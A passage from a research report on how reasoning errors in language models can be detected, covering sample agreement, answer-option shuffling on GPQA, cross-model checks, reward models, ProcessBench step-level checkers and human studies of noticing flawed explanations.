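The students also wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs aren't fully independent. They didn't record which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did (89 percent against 82 percent on average), but each model's majority answer was correct 48 percent of the time. A few of the GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have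 a wrong answer key, which makes some correct answers look like confident errors. The GPT-4.1 models weren't specially trained to reason, so the figures may not apply to reasoning models.

Agreement is more useful for saving computing power than for deciding what to believe. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus appeared, which reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20 without producing more errors. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked less well. The best version of this method got 36 percent of the questions right, while giving every question to GPT-4.1 mini got 40 percent.

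### Shuffling the options

Some agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options, as when a model always answers 417 because it is option B.

Ding tried this on 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56 percent. Both models also chose option D only about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples would therefore produce disagreement on many questions where a fixed order had given a confident majority.

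The shuffling also seemed to reduce accuracy, from 50 to 29 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain this. The correct answers in the original order were spread evenly over the four letters, so a habit of avoiding D should have lowered accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. The models may have seen some of the questions in their original order during training, or there may have been a mistake in matching the shuffled letters to the answers. The drops could also be due to chance, since there were only 48 questions and the error ranges overlap.

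Shuffling removes only the errors that depend on position. To look for errors with other causes, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, using ten samples per question. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Preferences for particular letters alone would have made the models agree on 27 to 38 percent of these questions. The result for Opus was not statistically significant.

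The two findings are compatible, even though this one seems to count against the cross-model probe. GPQA supplies the wrong answers, and models tend to choose the same ones, as other studies of multiple-choice tests have found. The models in Tan and colleagues' study had to write their own answers, so their errors could differ in many more ways. A second model is therefore likely to be a better check on free-form answers than on multiple-choice ones.

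### The right answer to a different question

An input-respecting error can occur in every sample or in only one, so checking whether samples agree won't reliably find it. A checker could instead read the question and the solution carefully and compare them, but there is some evidence that automatic checkers don't.

A reward model is a program trained to score solutions, often so that a system can generate several and keep the best. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by deleting parts of their input. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution did. It also had little effect on how well the reward models chose the best solution. A Qwen maths model answered 64.4 percent of the problems correctly, averaged over four tests. Using a reward model to choose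 the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5 percent with the question included and 66.1 percent without it.

A reward model that chooses between solutions almost as well without the question will probably give a high score to a well-argued solution to the wrong problem. The wrong answer to the kiwi problem is one such solution, since its arithmetic is valid and a reader needs the question to know that the small kiwis should count.

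The experiment doesn't test such cases directly, though. A written solution usually repeats most of the question, so a reward model can often work out the problem from the solution alone. If most wrong solutions contained visible mistakes in the working, the question would also add little, even for a reward model that made full use of it. Xu and colleagues also found that replacing the numbers in the question changed the scores much more than deleting the question did, so the reward models detected when the solution's numbers didn't match the question's. They should therefore be better at catching an invented number, such as a starting stock of 447 pens, than a misreading that uses the right numbers in the wrong way.

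### Finding the first wrong step

A step-consistent error is easier to fix than a less coherent one but harder to notice, because the checker has to find the one step where it began. Suppose a checker has a 60 percent chance of noticing any given faulty step, which is about how well GPT-4o did in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests when it was given the correct premises for each step. If the only fault in a solution is 12 × 8 = 86, the checker would catch it 60 percent of the time. If a less coherent solution had three separate faults, and the checker noticed each one independently, it would catch at least one of them 94 percent of the time.

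ProcessBench, a widely used test of this ability, contains solutions by various models to maths problems that range from school to olympiad level. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, each solution has a label for the position of its first wrong step, or a label saying that it has none. The checker has to find that position. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the score, which combines the accuracy on wrong solutions (a) with the accuracy on correct ones (b):

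F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that approves everything gets b = 1 but a = 0, so it scores 0. A checker that finds the first error in half of the flawed solutions and approves 95 percent of the correct ones scores about 0.66.

ProcessBench ignores everything after the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the usual reason, that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean to call one of them correct. It labels the beginnings of solutions instead of single steps, and once a beginning contains an error, every longer one counts as wrong too. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust an answer. It also means that checkers don't have to recognize valid steps that rest on false ones, which Mukherjee and colleagues found very difficult for them. But a solution may contain a second, unrelated mistake, and a checker can do well on ProcessBench without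 having to find one.

Good checkers still seem to need many examples with labels for individual steps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a new training method improved the score by 9.2 percent over an ordinary checker trained on the same kind of data, but the best overall result came from an existing Qwen checker trained on many more labeled steps. A checker trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly.

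Knowing how the steps connect isn't enough for a model to detect errors reliably. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct premises for every step instead of letting it choose them, its accuracy rose from 55 to 60 percent on steps with their own error but fell from 45 to 42 percent on errors inherited from earlier steps. A program marks the inherited errors once GPT-4o has found their source, so the main obstacle seems to be finding the source.

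### The first visible sign may come later

A checker that works forward through a solution may also flag the wrong step. Suppose a model misreads the pens problem and writes that the shop sells 30 boxes. It calculates that 30 boxes hold 240 pens, then subtracts 240 from 96 and gets −144 pens left. A checker that accepted the earlier steps might reject the last one, since a shop can't have a negative number of pens. But the subtraction is correct, and the mistake is the word "boxes" two steps earlier.

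*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing such errors to their source. The method checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and repeats both checks. If the problem remains, the method lists the steps that may have caused it and compares them, partly by rewriting them.

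Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second check never delays the first alarm, which follows directly from the definitions. An earlier alarm is useful only if it isn't false, so the method depends on how accurate the second check is in practice. They report consistent improvements over other checkers on medical questions and other kinds of reasoning.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models also checked their own work, about 19 times per trace while still working on a solution and about 6 times after reaching an answer. When a model corrected an earlier step along the way, the new version was more likely to be right and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. According to earlier studies that *ReasoningFlow* cites, most checks of a finished answer just repeat it, whether or not it is right. Models therefore seem to be poor at criticizing their own finished, internally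 consistent solutions, although counting corrections can't show how many errors they overlooked along the way.

### What people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in orderly reasoning. Each of 800 people saw an image and a short description of a situation, and judged one step-by-step explanation from a model of why someone's behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the image or the description.

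| Explanation | What the change damages | People who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | 16% |
| Missing step | Neither agreement between the steps nor respect for the input | 39% |
| Contradiction | Agreement between the steps | 69% |
| Invented detail | Respect for the input | 66% |

The middle column uses this report's senses of coherence, which do not appear in the study. On that reading, people were much better at noticing errors that broke some form of coherence. When an explanation was sound, 16 percent of people still reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while each of the other two errors raised it by more than 50.

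A reader may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, as the researchers acknowledge, in which case the explanation was shorter but not necessarily wrong. Readers also cannot check a moral judgment by redoing a calculation, as they can with a maths problem. And a participant who answered yes may have had something other than the added flaw in mind. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this last problem by asking people to pick the step that contains the error and comparing their choice with the known location.

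People who overlooked a flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Their trust ratings averaged 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for sound explanations and 1.99 among people who noticed the flaw. Noticing the flaw may not have caused the lower trust, since someone who disagreed with the model's verdict may have distrusted it from the start and looked harder for a mistake.

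Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50 percent of explanations with words such as "perhaps" and 41 percent of those with words such as "definitely". These averages appear to include explanations without errors, because people reported errors in about 58 percent of the flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues found the largest effect when the error was a missing step.

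Six models that could read images had the same difficulty as people, detecting 30 to 68 percent of the missing steps and 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. In a separate test, the checker examined each explanation five times. It noticed every contradiction each time, but failed all five times to notice 58 percent of the missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that the six models wrote themselves.

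### Knowing what to look for

A patterned error is easier to detect if the pattern suggests a specific test, such as rechecking every multiplication for dropped carries or shuffling the answer options. Neither test depends on how tidy the solution looks, and both work even when the model repeats the error in every sample.

Being able to predict a kind of error doesn't mean being able to detect each instance of it. A theory about dropped carries may correctly predict that 12 × 8 will sometimes come out as 86, but it can't be used to tell which of a thousand multiplications went wrong. A calculator can check all thousand exactly, but for most kinds of error, the only available test is itself fallible. For example, the maps that Zhao and colleagues drew of Llama's internal computation can catch most faulty arithmetic steps only by flagging many correct ones too.

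In Park and colleagues' tests, a model detected more missing steps when the prompt described the error. It detected 31 percent of them when asked generally to look for mistakes and 79 percent when the prompt described the three types of flaw, and it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound explanations in both cases. A prompt that asked only about missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but false alarms rose to 50 percent.

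Suppose 10 of 100 explanations lack an important step and the other 90 are sound. The general prompt would find three of the ten and wrongly flag 18 sound explanations. The prompt that describes the flaws would find eight and also wrongly flag 18. The prompt about missing steps would find nine, but a person would have to read 54 flagged explanations to identify them.
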